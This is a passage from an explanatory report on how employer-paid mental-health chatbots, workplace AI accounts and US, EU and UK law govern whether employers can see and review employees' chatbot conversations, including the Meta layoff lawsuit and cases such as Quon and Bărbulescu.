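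Many kept confiding in the chatbots anyway. About half had found professional help too expensive or hard to get, and seven said that the immediate relief outweighed a distant risk. That choice seems reasonable for someone who can't afford a therapist.

The study included 21people recruited through one online platform, so it can't establish how common these beliefs are. It does show that people can fear their employer's access and still misunderstand the law they expect to prevent it.

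There is little direct evidence on whether employees avoid employer-paid chatbots for fear of being seen. Before chatbots, some staff avoided therapists hired by their employer because they thought what they said might be used against them. During the pandemic, a health care group in Singapore offered the Wysa chatbot to its staff, and 422 of the 527 who joined completed at least two sessions. Most of those who joined were therefore willing to use it, but the people most afraid of their employer would never have signed up.

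### What the employer receives

The companies that sell these services to employers all promise some confidentiality, but their terms differ on what happens in an emergency and whether the employer learns who uses the service.

| Service | What the employer may learn about one person | What it receives about the group | If a user seems to be in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wysa | Usage and safety data, if the employer requires it | Reports and statistics | Wysa offers helplines and may inform the employer |
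| Wysa Assure | No individual scores | Aggregate usage reports | The app directs the user to helplines |
| Headspace | Name, email address, registration date and date of last use | Totals, such as the number of users | Ebb shows crisis resources; Headspace may disclose information to protect someone's safety |
| Lyra | Name, email address and completion status, for wellness programmes | De-identified figures on use and results | The chatbot alerts a human; Lyra may disclose information in an emergency |
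| Unmind | Nothing that identifies her | Themes from conversations, average wellbeing scores | The chatbot directs the user to professional help |

The most personal information an employer gets from Headspace is that someone uses the service. The company's privacy policy states that it may give an employer names and dates "in limited cases". But *Will my Benefit Sponsor or people I work with know*, a Headspace help page for users, says the employer will receive the person's contact information, whether she registered and when she was last active. Headspace does not normally pass on details of what people do in the app. Many people use it only to meditate or get to sleep, so being on the list would reveal much less than being on a list of therapy patients.

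Under Lyra Health's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 15 September, an employer does not get what people write in intake forms or say to therapists, unless the law permits it or the person agrees. Lyra gives employers de-identified figures instead, although they may learn who has finished a wellness programme. Vanderbilt University has told its staff that Lyra shares no personally identifiable information. Lyra's general policy does not include that guarantee, but it may be true at Vanderbilt because employers can agree stricter terms with Lyra.

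Wysa's *Global Privacy Policy* (2017), last revised in June 2026, is the most worrying of these for an employee. Wysa calls its customers "Institutions", a term broad enough to include employers. It may share a user's "usage and safety data" with an Institution that requires it, and may inform the Institution if its chatbot detects an apparent emergency. An older set of answers for employees said that their organisation had no access to their conversations. Both statements could be true, since an employer can receive a warning about someone without being able to open her chat, but an employee who had read only the older answers would be surprised that her employer could be warned.

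Wysa's terms also depend on the product, so two employees who both use Wysa could have quite different protection. Wysa Assure, an app developed with the insurer Swiss Re, has its own policy, in which Wysa (2023) promises anonymous use and directs people in crisis to helplines. That policy, revised in May 2026, does not mention any alert to the employer.

People at the app company may also see parts of a conversation. Wysa states that no real people can listen to what users discuss with its chatbot, but also that its staff frequently check its language model's replies. Those replies could reveal what a user typed, such as an account of panic attacks before meetings with a manager. At Unmind, a small group of psychologists and data scientists may review pseudonymised samples of conversations with its chatbot, Nova. Unmind also reports general themes from conversations to employers, but not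 the conversations themselves.

Themes and averages protect people only if the group is large enough. Kyan Health also sells wellbeing services to employers, and its *Privacy Policy* sets a minimum group size of 10 people and a standard size of 30. Unmind's *What can my employer see* says Unmind will withhold an average wellbeing score if "only a few people" have answered, but gives no number. Wysa's global policy sets no minimum.

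A minimum group size matters more as reports become more detailed. Wysa has advertised word clouds of employees' concerns, broken down by location. In an office of six, a cloud with "panic" and "manager" in large letters might lead people to guess who had used those words. Employers give Lyra employees' job titles and departments for its usage reports, so it could presumably produce narrow breakdowns too. Even a minimum of ten would not stop an employer from comparing two overlapping groups to infer something about the people who are in only one of them.

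### The same message in setting (d)

In setting (d), the employee sends her message about the panic attacks and her manager through an employer-paid wellbeing app on her own phone. The app company stores a record of the message, possibly for a long time. Wysa, for example, keeps conversation data for up to ten years unless the law or its contract with the employer sets another limit. It removes personal identifiers, and users can delete their conversations with a "reset my data" button.

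Her employer normally can't open the record. Headspace might tell it that she has an account and used it on Tuesday, while Unmind and Wysa Assure should give it only figures about the whole group. Her words are therefore much safer from her employer than in a workplace account, but slightly less safe than in a personal account on the same phone, where nobody sends her employer any reports.

The provider of the language model may also receive a user's message. Wysa has arranged for its model provider to store nothing, while Unmind says OpenAI processes anonymised data and deletes it after 30 days.

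She could lose some of this protection by opening the app on her work laptop, where her employer's software may capture what she types. Panic attacks are not an emergency in themselves, but if she wrote "I can't go on like this" about her manager, Wysa's software might treat the message as one, and Wysa could inform her employer. She would do better to draft the complaint somewhere else.

### BetterHelp and Replika

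Regulators have acted against mental-health and companion services that mishandled what users told them, usually long after users had lost control of the information. In March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused BetterHelp, which connects people with human therapists online, of sharing users' data for advertising after promising to keep it private. The FTC said BetterHelp gave Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo users' email addresses, IP addresses and information from its health questionnaire.

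The FTC could bring this case without relying on HIPAA because it can act against any business that deceives consumers. It also alleged that BetterHelp had displayed a seal implying that it complied with HIPAA. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the final order bans it from sharing health data for advertising. The money went to about 800,000 people, or just under $10 each, including people whose search for a therapist had reached Facebook.

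This approach works best against a company that breaks a clear promise, and less well against one that promises very little. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain, among other things, how they use and share what people tell the chatbots. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

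European regulators can act even when a company has not broken a promise, because companies there need a legal basis to use personal data at all. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the US company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a valid legal basis, had given users inadequate information and had no system for checking their ages, even though Luka said children could not use the app. The authority opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

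### State laws

Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states this year. Most of the enacted laws are about children, suicide and chatbots that pose as people, but Utah also restricts the sharing of conversations.

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) bars a company that supplies a mental-health chatbot from selling a Utah user's messages or identifiable health information, or sharing them with any third party. The company may still share the health information with a health care provider if the user consents, with the user's health plan if the user asks, and with a contractor that needs it to make the chatbot work. If it shares the information with a contractor, both companies must follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as if HIPAA applied to them.

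None of these exceptions covers an employer as such. If a Utah employee described her panic attacks to a chatbot that met the definition, the company could not pass her messages to her employer just because the employer was paying for the chatbot. It also could not use them to decide which products to advertise to her, though it could use them to decide whether to show her an advert for the chatbot itself.

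Utah's definition covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have with a therapist, but only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition, or a reasonable person would believe that it can. This excludes apps that only play scripted meditations, and probably most uses of ChatGPT. Unmind describes Nova as general wellbeing support and not clinical advice, but a disclaimer like that might not keep a chatbot outside the definition if reasonable users believed it could help them manage their anxiety.

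Utah's law sets no retention period and does not stop the supplier from training its own models on what users type. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, but the law gives users no right to sue. A separate Utah provision encourages stronger safeguards by letting suppliers file a policy with the state that includes compliance with HIPAA's rules.

Nevada instead forbids AI systems to provide mental or behavioural healthcare or claim that they can, with fines of up to $15,000, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. This may protect people from bad treatment, but it does little for the privacy of those who confide in a chatbot anyway. It may also encourage companies to call their products "wellness" products, which HIPAA is less likely to cover.

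Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The three lawyers find four common themes: telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting children, responding to suicidal users, and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Confidentiality is not among them, so a company could do all four and still share an adult's conversations if no other law or promise prevented it.

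The newest laws still focus on children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's governor signed a set of bills in September that includes limits on children's chatbot sessions. New York followed in October with a law against unsafe chatbot features for minors. It requires providers to delete the data they use to verify ages, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. This privacy rule does not cover the conversations themselves.

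Utah's legislators considered going further this year with *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), a bill that proposed data-protection duties for companies that run companion chatbots. But Utah is not among the 12 states that Tobey and colleagues list as having passed companion-chatbot laws.

Enforcement may become stronger in Washington and Oregon. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that both states let individuals sue under their companion-chatbot laws, and that Oregon sets damages by statute. Users there would not have to wait for a regulator to act, but they could sue only over the duties those laws impose.

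### When a user discloses suicidal thoughts

Suppose an employee writes to an emotional-support chatbot her employer pays for that she has been thinking about killing herself. Almost everyone would want the company that runs the chatbot to respond. But that company might tell her employer, and her manager may be part of the reason she feels this way.

Software is usually the first to react to a suicidal message. Ebb, Nova and Wysa Assure would show a user a helpline or direct them to professional help, which the apps can do without telling anyone else. All 12 companion-chatbot laws require companies to detect suicidal messages and refer users to help. The software has to examine what everyone writes to do this, and it may leave a record of which users it flagged.

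Lyra involves a person sooner. Its chatbot, Lyra AI, supports people between sessions with a human coach. The coach switches it on only after the client consents, and the software notifies a human if it detects what Lyra calls a "high alert" situation. Lyra may also have the employee's home address and phone number, which it collects from employers in advance in case it has to send emergency care. It could therefore send help without telling the employer why. However, its policy allows it to disclose information to outsiders in an emergency, and does not rule out the employer.

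Wysa may inform the employer when a user is in danger, but its policy does not specify what the message would contain. Wysa lets people use a nickname, and it receives a code instead of their login details when they sign in through their employer, so it might be able to report only that someone at the company was in danger. Managers might then try to work out who it was, which would expose the employee without necessarily getting her help any faster.

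Telling the employer could sometimes save a life. If an employee were alone on a night shift, her employer might be the only one who knew where she was. If she were a pilot or a train driver, other people could be in danger too.

False alarms are a strong reason not to alert employers routinely. Suppose 10,000 employees use an app and 20 of them are in serious danger during a year. If the software recognises 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 18 people who need urgent help and about 100 who do not. A mistaken helpline message would briefly irritate those 100 people, but a mistaken message to their employer could affect how their managers treat them for years.

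Employees who know the app may alert their employer may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, so the software can't detect them. For most jobs, it seems better to offer a helpline first, then have a trained person at the app company contact the user and call the emergency services if the user's life appears to be in danger. The employer should be told only if it can do something the app company and emergency services can't, such as finding the user in a building.

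Utah's law is stricter because its ban on sharing has no exception for emergencies. A mental-health chatbot company that told an employer about a suicidal user in Utah would appear to break the law, unless another law required the disclosure. The ban would protect the user from an unnecessary report to her manager. Read literally, it would also stop the company from giving her messages to an ambulance service, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

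Rules can't remove the conflict between keeping users anonymous and sending them help in an emergency. An app that doesn't have an employee's name can't tell her employer that she is suicidal, but it also can't send an ambulance to her home. Lyra can send help because it knows who she is and may have her address.

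## The right to review under United States law

A US employer that can open an employee's chat log is usually allowed to read it, at least if the log comes from a workplace account. No federal statute deals specifically with employers and chatbot conversations, so courts apply older rules on searches, wiretaps and stored messages, which judges and legislators mostly wrote with telephones and email in mind.

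### A reasonable expectation of privacy

Many of these disputes depend on whether the employee had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". The phrase comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the Supreme Court ruled that FBI agents should have obtained a warrant before recording a man's calls from a public phone booth. Justice Harlan proposed the two-part test that courts still use, which requires that the person actually expected privacy and that society is prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

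*Katz* was about the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government, so it covers searches by a city employer but not by a private one such as a bank. Employees of private companies mostly rely on state law, especially a civil claim called intrusion upon seclusion. They generally have to prove that the employer deliberately intruded on something private in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

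An employee can expect less privacy on a system her employer owns because she knows other people administer it, and less still if a written policy warns that the company may monitor it. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026), Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advises anyone using a work-issued machine to expect some type of monitoring.

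An employer's promise of privacy may not protect an employee's messages. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a company dismissed an employee over emails he had sent to his supervisor. He alleged that the company had assured staff it would not intercept their emails or dismiss anyone over them. A federal court in Pennsylvania ruled that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages he had chosen to send over the company's email system, even if the company had made that promise. Other courts do not have to follow this decision, but it shows the risk of relying on a statement like "We do not read your chats".

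### The employer's argument

An employer might defend reading an employee's prompts like this:

1. The account belongs to the company.
2. The laptop belongs to the company.
3. The company told employees that it might monitor what they type.
4. Therefore, the company may read what they type.

An employer owns a workplace account but not an employee's personal one. The employer owns the laptop in both cases, but that does not give it ownership of a personal ChatGPT account used on the laptop, whose saved conversations are on OpenAI's servers.

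Whether a company has notified employees that it may review their chatbot prompts depends on exactly what it told them. A 2015 policy covering "email and internet use" probably includes prompts, but an employee could dispute that. Managers also sometimes contradict the written policy, as happened in the best-known case on the subject.

Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that the company may read the conversations. Other laws limit what it may look for and what it may do with what it finds.

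### City of Ontario v. Quon

The city of Ontario, California, issued police sergeant Jeff Quon a pager that could send text messages. According to *City of Ontario v. Quon, 130 S. Ct. 2619 (2010)*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer, he had signed a policy under which users should expect no privacy, and had learned at a meeting that the department could audit texts just as it could emails. He was later told that nobody would audit his texts as long as he paid for any beyond the monthly limit.

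Officers kept exceeding the limit, so the police chief ordered a review to find out whether it was too low for the work. The city obtained transcripts of two months of Quon's messages from the wireless company, Arch Wireless. Many were personal, some of them sexually explicit, and the department disciplined him.

All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the search was lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Employees’ Right to Privacy in Their Electronic Communications* explains that they assumed, without deciding, that Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy. They therefore did not settle whether an informal assurance can outweigh a written policy. They still found the search reasonable because the city had a genuine work-related purpose and did not search excessively. For example, its investigator had removed the messages Quon sent while off duty.

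If the employee with the panic attacks worked for a city, the city could probably justify checking one afternoon of her workplace chats for a data leak, but it would have more trouble justifying her manager reading six months of them out of curiosity.

Private employers do not have to meet this standard. Kelly (2010), in *Employer's Review of Text Messages on Company Pager Reasonable*, stresses that the decision applies only to government employment. The decision still gives private employers some support, because Justice Kennedy remarked in his opinion that a review like this one would be "reasonable and normal in the private-employer context" (InfoLawGroup, *Quon*, 2010).

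### The federal statutes

Two federal statutes apply to both private and public employers. The Wiretap Act covers messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act covers messages that a communications service stores. Both have exceptions that employers often use.

| | Wiretap Act | Stored Communications Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Intercepting the contents of a message in transit | Getting into a communications service without authorisation and obtaining stored messages |
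| Exception for consent | One party to the communication has agreed | A user has authorised access to her own messages |
| Exception for the service provider | The provider may intercept messages where necessary to run the service or protect its rights or property | The provider may authorise access to what it stores |

Employers usually get consent through a monitoring policy, but courts may interpret that consent narrowly. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman knew that her company monitored sales calls. Her supervisor listened in when a friend phoned her and they discussed her interview for another job. A federal appeals court ruled that she had consented to the monitoring of sales calls but not personal ones, and that a supervisor could listen to a personal call only long enough to tell that it was personal.

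By the same reasoning, an employee who agreed that her company could collect prompts "to prevent data leaks" might not have agreed to let it read about her panic attacks. Her argument would be much weaker if the policy covered everything typed on a work laptop. The court's compromise is also harder to apply to software, because a supervisor can stop listening when a call turns personal, but a program that captures prompts normally stores the whole conversation.

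The exception for providers helps an employer that runs its own system. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), another appeals court allowed an insurance company to search emails on its own server because the company provided the email service. It is less clear that an employer "provides" a chatbot that it rents from OpenAI or Anthropic.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ontario v. Quon*, Quon and the people he had texted also sued Arch Wireless for giving the city the transcripts. An appeals court ruled that the company had violated the Stored Communications Act because the city paid for the service but was neither the sender nor the recipient of the messages. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision. An employer that collects chats from an outside provider would therefore be wise to get its employees' consent rather than rely on having paid for the service.

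### Personal webmail on a work computer

The clearest guide to personal accounts is *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a dispute between two New York fitness businesses. Pure Power's owner suspected that a former employee had been setting up a rival. He had left his Hotmail login details stored on a work computer, and she used them to open his account. There she found his Gmail password and read that account too.

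Under Pure Power's policy, employees had no right to privacy in anything they stored on or sent through its system. A federal court in Manhattan ruled that the policy did not cover these emails, which were on Microsoft's and Google's servers. The court also found that the man had not agreed to the search by leaving his password behind, just as leaving a house key at the front desk would not give whoever found it permission to search the house.

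The court found that Pure Power had violated the Stored Communications Act. It had not violated the Wiretap Act, because the emails had already arrived when the owner read them.

### Settings (a) and (b)

In setting (a), where the employee uses a workplace account on her work laptop, all three premises of the employer's argument are likely true. A private employer with a clear policy can almost certainly read her message lawfully in most states. She would have a better case if the employer had promised in its policy to review chats only for specific reasons and someone read hers for a different one.

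In setting (b), she uses a personal account on the same laptop, and the employer's right to review what she types depends on how it gets the text. If its software captures her prompt as she sends it, the Wiretap Act probably applies, and a policy that clearly covers personal accounts would give the employer a good defence. The employer could then also search the copy in its own archive.

If a manager instead finds her ChatGPT account signed in and reads her saved conversations, his conduct is close to that of Pure Power's owner. A policy about the work laptop would be a weak justification for reading conversations she had at home on her phone.

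Few rulings deal specifically with chatbots, and none of these cases involved one. Whether a chatbot counts as a communications service under the Stored Communications Act is also unsettled, since the user is writing to a program and not to another person. In May, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described privacy litigation over generative AI as still in its infancy. Some early rulings had let claims proceed under California's wiretap law, but those claims concerned AI companies that listened to and transcribed calls, not employers that read prompts.

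### State laws on notice

Three states have statutes that require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring.

| State | In force since | What the employer must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2022 | Give new staff written notice, have them acknowledge it, and post it where employees can see it | $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second, $3,000 for each later one |
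| Connecticut | 1998 | Give prior written notice of the types of monitoring it may use | The same as New York |
| Delaware | 2001 | Show a notice each day an employee uses its email or internet, or give one notice that she acknowledges | $100 per violation |

None of the three laws was written for chatbots, but New York's covers monitoring of "internet access or usage", which would include a prompt typed into ChatGPT. Connecticut lets an employer skip the notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law, violating someone's legal rights or creating a hostile workplace, and that monitoring may produce evidence of it. An employer investigating a harassment complaint could therefore sometimes start monitoring without warning anyone.

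An employer that has given the notice may monitor as before, so these laws benefit employees only by making them aware of the monitoring.

### California

Employees in California have more privacy rights than those in most other states. The right to privacy in the state's constitution binds private companies as well as the government. California's wiretap law also generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation.

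The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees since January 2023, but only at larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. Employees can ask what personal information their employer holds about them and ask for some of it to be corrected or deleted. They can also limit some uses of sensitive information, such as health data. The employer may not punish them for asking.

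For an employee who wonders whether her company has stored her prompts, the right to ask may be the most useful of these rights. Her employer can still refuse to delete the prompts if it needs them for a legal duty or certain internal purposes. She might also hesitate to send a request that draws her employer's attention to them.

Lawmakers have recently paid more attention to automated decisions about workers than to employers reading workers' messages. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have required human review when an employer relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* describes another California proposal, AB 1018, which would require bias testing. The firm also notes that new state regulations already forbid automated systems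 that have a discriminatory effect based on sex or disability. None of these measures would stop a manager from reading a worker's chat logs.

### Union organising and medical information

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions. An employer may not spy on this activity or give employees the impression that it is doing so. A company that searched its chat logs for the word "union" to find out who was organising would probably break the law, even if it owned every account.

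In a 2022 memo, the chief lawyer of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the act, urged the board to presume that much more electronic monitoring is illegal. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, but the ban on spying on organisers remains because it comes from the act and older decisions.

The act would probably not protect the employee's complaint about her manager if she is acting only for herself, and asking a chatbot for help does not count as acting together with colleagues. She would have a much better claim if she asked it to draft a letter for her whole team to sign, because the act can also protect someone who is trying to start a group effort.

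The Americans with Disabilities Act offers some protection for what she wrote about her panic attacks. An employer with at least 15 staff may make medical inquiries of an employee only if they are job-related and necessary for the business. It must keep the answers confidential and separate from her personnel file. The same confidentiality rule covers medical information from a voluntary health programme at work.

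Searching everyone's prompts for "anxiety" or "medication" looks a lot like a medical inquiry, though courts have not settled the point. If an investigator read about the panic attacks while looking for a leaked document, the confidentiality rule might not apply, because courts have generally limited it to information an employer asked for. The employer still could not lawfully dismiss her because of a disability it learned about this way, though she would have to prove that the disability was the reason.

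### The lawsuit over Meta's monitoring

The most prominent US case on AI and workplace monitoring this year is about how an employer allegedly used monitoring data. Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company anonymously in federal court in California on 13 July 2026. They were among about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, whom Meta had selected for layoffs. All 26 had taken or sought protected leave, or had asked for adjustments for a disability.

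According to the complaint described in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026), Meta continuously gathered keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and emails from work devices, and turned them into productivity scores. It also allegedly used Metamate, its internal chatbot, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own communications and documents.

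Meta allegedly also graded staff on how much they used AI. The complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), describes dashboards that sorted employees into categories such as "AI Native" and "AI Enabled". Someone on maternity leave types nothing and uses no AI, so her scores would fall. The plaintiffs say Meta did not pause the systems for people on leave or correct their scores before choosing whom to lay off.

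Meta denies this. One of its HR directors stated in a sworn declaration that human managers, not AI, made the selections, using criteria such as past performance ratings, location and skills. This does not fully answer the complaint, because the plaintiffs also allege that employees' use of AI influenced their performance ratings.

The complaint makes 21 claims, mainly under laws on leave, disability and sex discrimination. One of its arguments is "disparate impact", which means that a seemingly neutral rule can be illegal if it falls more heavily on one group and is not necessary for the job. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still bring them (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*). The plaintiffs' choice of claims fits the general pattern of US law, in which a dismissal is often easier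 to challenge than the monitoring behind it.

In April, Meta announced a separate programme, the Model Capability Initiative, which would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI. It said it would not use the data for anything else. More than 1,500 people signed a petition objecting to the monitoring itself. Within weeks, and without a court ruling, Meta partly conceded by letting staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later in June, it decided to pause the programme because of security concerns (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*).

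In the lawsuit, Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to temporarily block the layoffs. He found that the workers had raised "serious questions" but that money could later compensate for most of their losses, such as pay and health insurance. He was more concerned about four plaintiffs on work visas sponsored by Meta, who would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he ordered Meta to explain how it had selected them.

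At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the workers were also unlikely to win a longer-lasting injunction, because the evidence so far did not persuade him that they would probably succeed. He suggested that they ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions in arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

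Meta's employment agreements require arbitration for the main claims. Wiessner of Reuters reports that companies call arbitration faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, while critics say it often favours employers. Each worker will have a separate, confidential hearing, so even if an arbitrator establishes what Meta collected and how it used the data, other employees may never find out.

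## The right to review in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union and the UK, an employer may read an employee's messages only if doing so is necessary for a legitimate purpose and proportionate to it, meaning that it intrudes on the employee no more than the purpose justifies. This applies even if the employer owns the account, the laptop and the network. A clear monitoring policy is only one of the conditions, although in the United States it settles many disputes in the employer's favour.

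The law on employers reviewing employees' messages comes partly from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. All EU countries and the UK are parties to the convention. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against states, so an employee can't sue a private company there, but she can complain that her country's courts failed to protect her privacy.

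### Bărbulescu v. Romania

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer at a private company in Bucharest. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), he set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company's rules banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring of messages. In July 2007 the company circulated a notice warning staff that it would monitor their work and punish misconduct.

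From 5 to 13 July the company recorded the employee's messages as he sent them. It then asked him to explain his personal use of the internet, and he replied that he had used Messenger only for work. The company produced 45 pages of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. Five of the messages came from a separate personal account. The company dismissed him on 1 August.

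The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. One of them reasoned that the company had to read the messages because Bărbulescu denied that they were personal. A first panel of Strasbourg judges found no violation of his rights, but in 2017 the court's Grand Chamber disagreed by 11 votes to 6. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". Bărbulescu received €1,365 for his legal costs and no damages.

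The ruling does not forbid monitoring. The European Court of Human Rights faulted the Romanian courts for not checking whether the company had warned Bărbulescu that it might read the content of his messages, why it needed to, and whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The Court's question-and-answer document, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), lists six factors that national courts should consider.

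### A suspected leak and continuous scanning

The factors lead to different results for two employers. A competitor has obtained the first employer's confidential price list, which only three employees opened that week. The employer searches only those three people's workplace chat logs from that week for the name of the price list. The second employer copies every prompt from all 2,000 of its staff into an archive, where software scans them for anything suspicious.

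The first factor is notice. Employees must know in advance that they may be monitored and how, including whether the employer may read the content of their messages. Both employers can meet this requirement by telling staff clearly how they monitor them. If the first employer had never mentioned chat logs, it might cite a 2019 case in which the Strasbourg court accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket because the manager had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft. But those cameras filmed checkouts open to the public, so the case gives weaker support for secretly reading messages.

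The court also looks at whether the monitoring covers content or only the flow of messages, how many messages it takes in, how long it lasts and how many people see the results. The search for the price list covers three people, one week and one phrase. It would be less targeted if the investigator also collected everything the three people had typed in the 12 hours around each match. The scanning covers all content from everyone and never ends, though the employer can limit how many people see the results.

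An employer needs a legitimate reason to monitor employees' chatbot conversations, and a weightier one to read their content. It has a strong reason if, for example, a price list has leaked and there are three suspects. An employer facing only the general risk of a leak has a weaker reason, unless it is a bank or similar firm with a legal duty to supervise its staff's communications.

The next question is whether a less intrusive method would work. The first employer should probably check its file records before opening any chats, since those records may already show who copied the price list. Continuous scanning is hardest to defend on this point, because the second employer could instead block confidential documents before they leave, or sample its outgoing traffic as the city of Eindhoven did.

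The fifth factor is how the monitoring affects the employee and whether the employer uses the results for its declared purpose. If the employee with the panic attacks were one of the three suspects, the search might turn up her draft complaint. Using it against her would have nothing to do with the price list. The stated purpose of continuous scanning is so broad that almost any use could appear to fit it.

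Finally, the employer needs safeguards, above all a guarantee that it cannot read content unless it has first warned employees that it might. The first employer could have a lawyer run the search and record what she opens. The second could replace names with codes, which is a weaker safeguard.

The first search would therefore probably be lawful, and the second employer's archive probably would not be, at least in an ordinary company. The second employer might object that software alone reads nearly all the prompts, whereas a human at the first company reads three people's chats. This objection is fair if the software discards everything it does not flag, but much weaker if the company keeps the whole archive, since anyone with the right permissions could search it later.

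### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data, including storage. The UK kept its own version when it left the EU. The six bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, protecting someone's life, a public task, and the organisation's legitimate interests.

Employers can rarely rely on consent to read employees' chats, because few employees feel free to refuse. An employment contract justifies processing an employee's bank details to pay her, but carrying it out seldom requires reading her chats. A bank that must keep records of its advice to clients can rely on that legal obligation. Most other private employers would have to rely on legitimate interests, which requires them to show that they need the data and that the employee's interests do not outweigh theirs.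 Public authorities can't use this basis for their official tasks.

The GDPR also requires employers to collect no more data than they need. They must delete even lawfully collected data when they no longer need it, and they generally may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. For example, a company that keeps an archive to investigate leaks could not use it for appraisals simply because it already had the text.

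Some kinds of data have extra protection, including data about health, trade union membership, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Employers may process these only with a second justification from a separate list, which does not include legitimate interests. The justifications employers use most are duties under employment law and the need to bring or defend a legal claim. An employer that searched prompts for "union" to find out who had joined one would struggle to rely on either.

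Continuous capture of prompts also collects health data, such as the employee's account of her panic attacks. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set unless an exception covers it. An archive of everyone's prompts closely resembles such a set. Read literally, the ruling would also make many ordinary email archives unlawful, so courts may apply it more loosely to employers.

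### Asking for a copy

The GDPR entitles European employees to a free copy of the personal data their employer holds about them, normally within a month, along with an explanation of why the employer holds it, how long it will keep it and who has received it. The right covers prompts in a compliance archive as well as those still visible in the chatbot.

Employees can use this right when preparing for a dispute. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a patient who wanted his dental records for a possible claim against his dentist did not have to give a reason for asking. It also ruled that year that a Finnish bank employee who was a customer of the bank could find out when and why colleagues had looked at his customer data, but normally not who they were. An employee could make the same argument to find out whether anyone has opened her chatbot conversations.

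The right can also work against her. Her draft complaint contains personal data about her manager, so he could ask for a copy of what the company holds about him. The company may withhold material to protect other people's rights and would have a good reason to withhold a complaint she never sent, but someone would have to read the draft to decide.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. It also describes a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes proposed by the European Commission, would weaken workers' data protection. As first proposed, the package would let organisations refuse access requests they consider abusive because the person has a purpose other than data protection. An employer could try to use this against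 someone collecting evidence for a tribunal.

### Works councils in Germany

The GDPR lets countries add their own rules for employment. German employees have an unusually strong protection in the works council, a body elected by staff in workplaces with at least five employees. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces or uses technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this requirement to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

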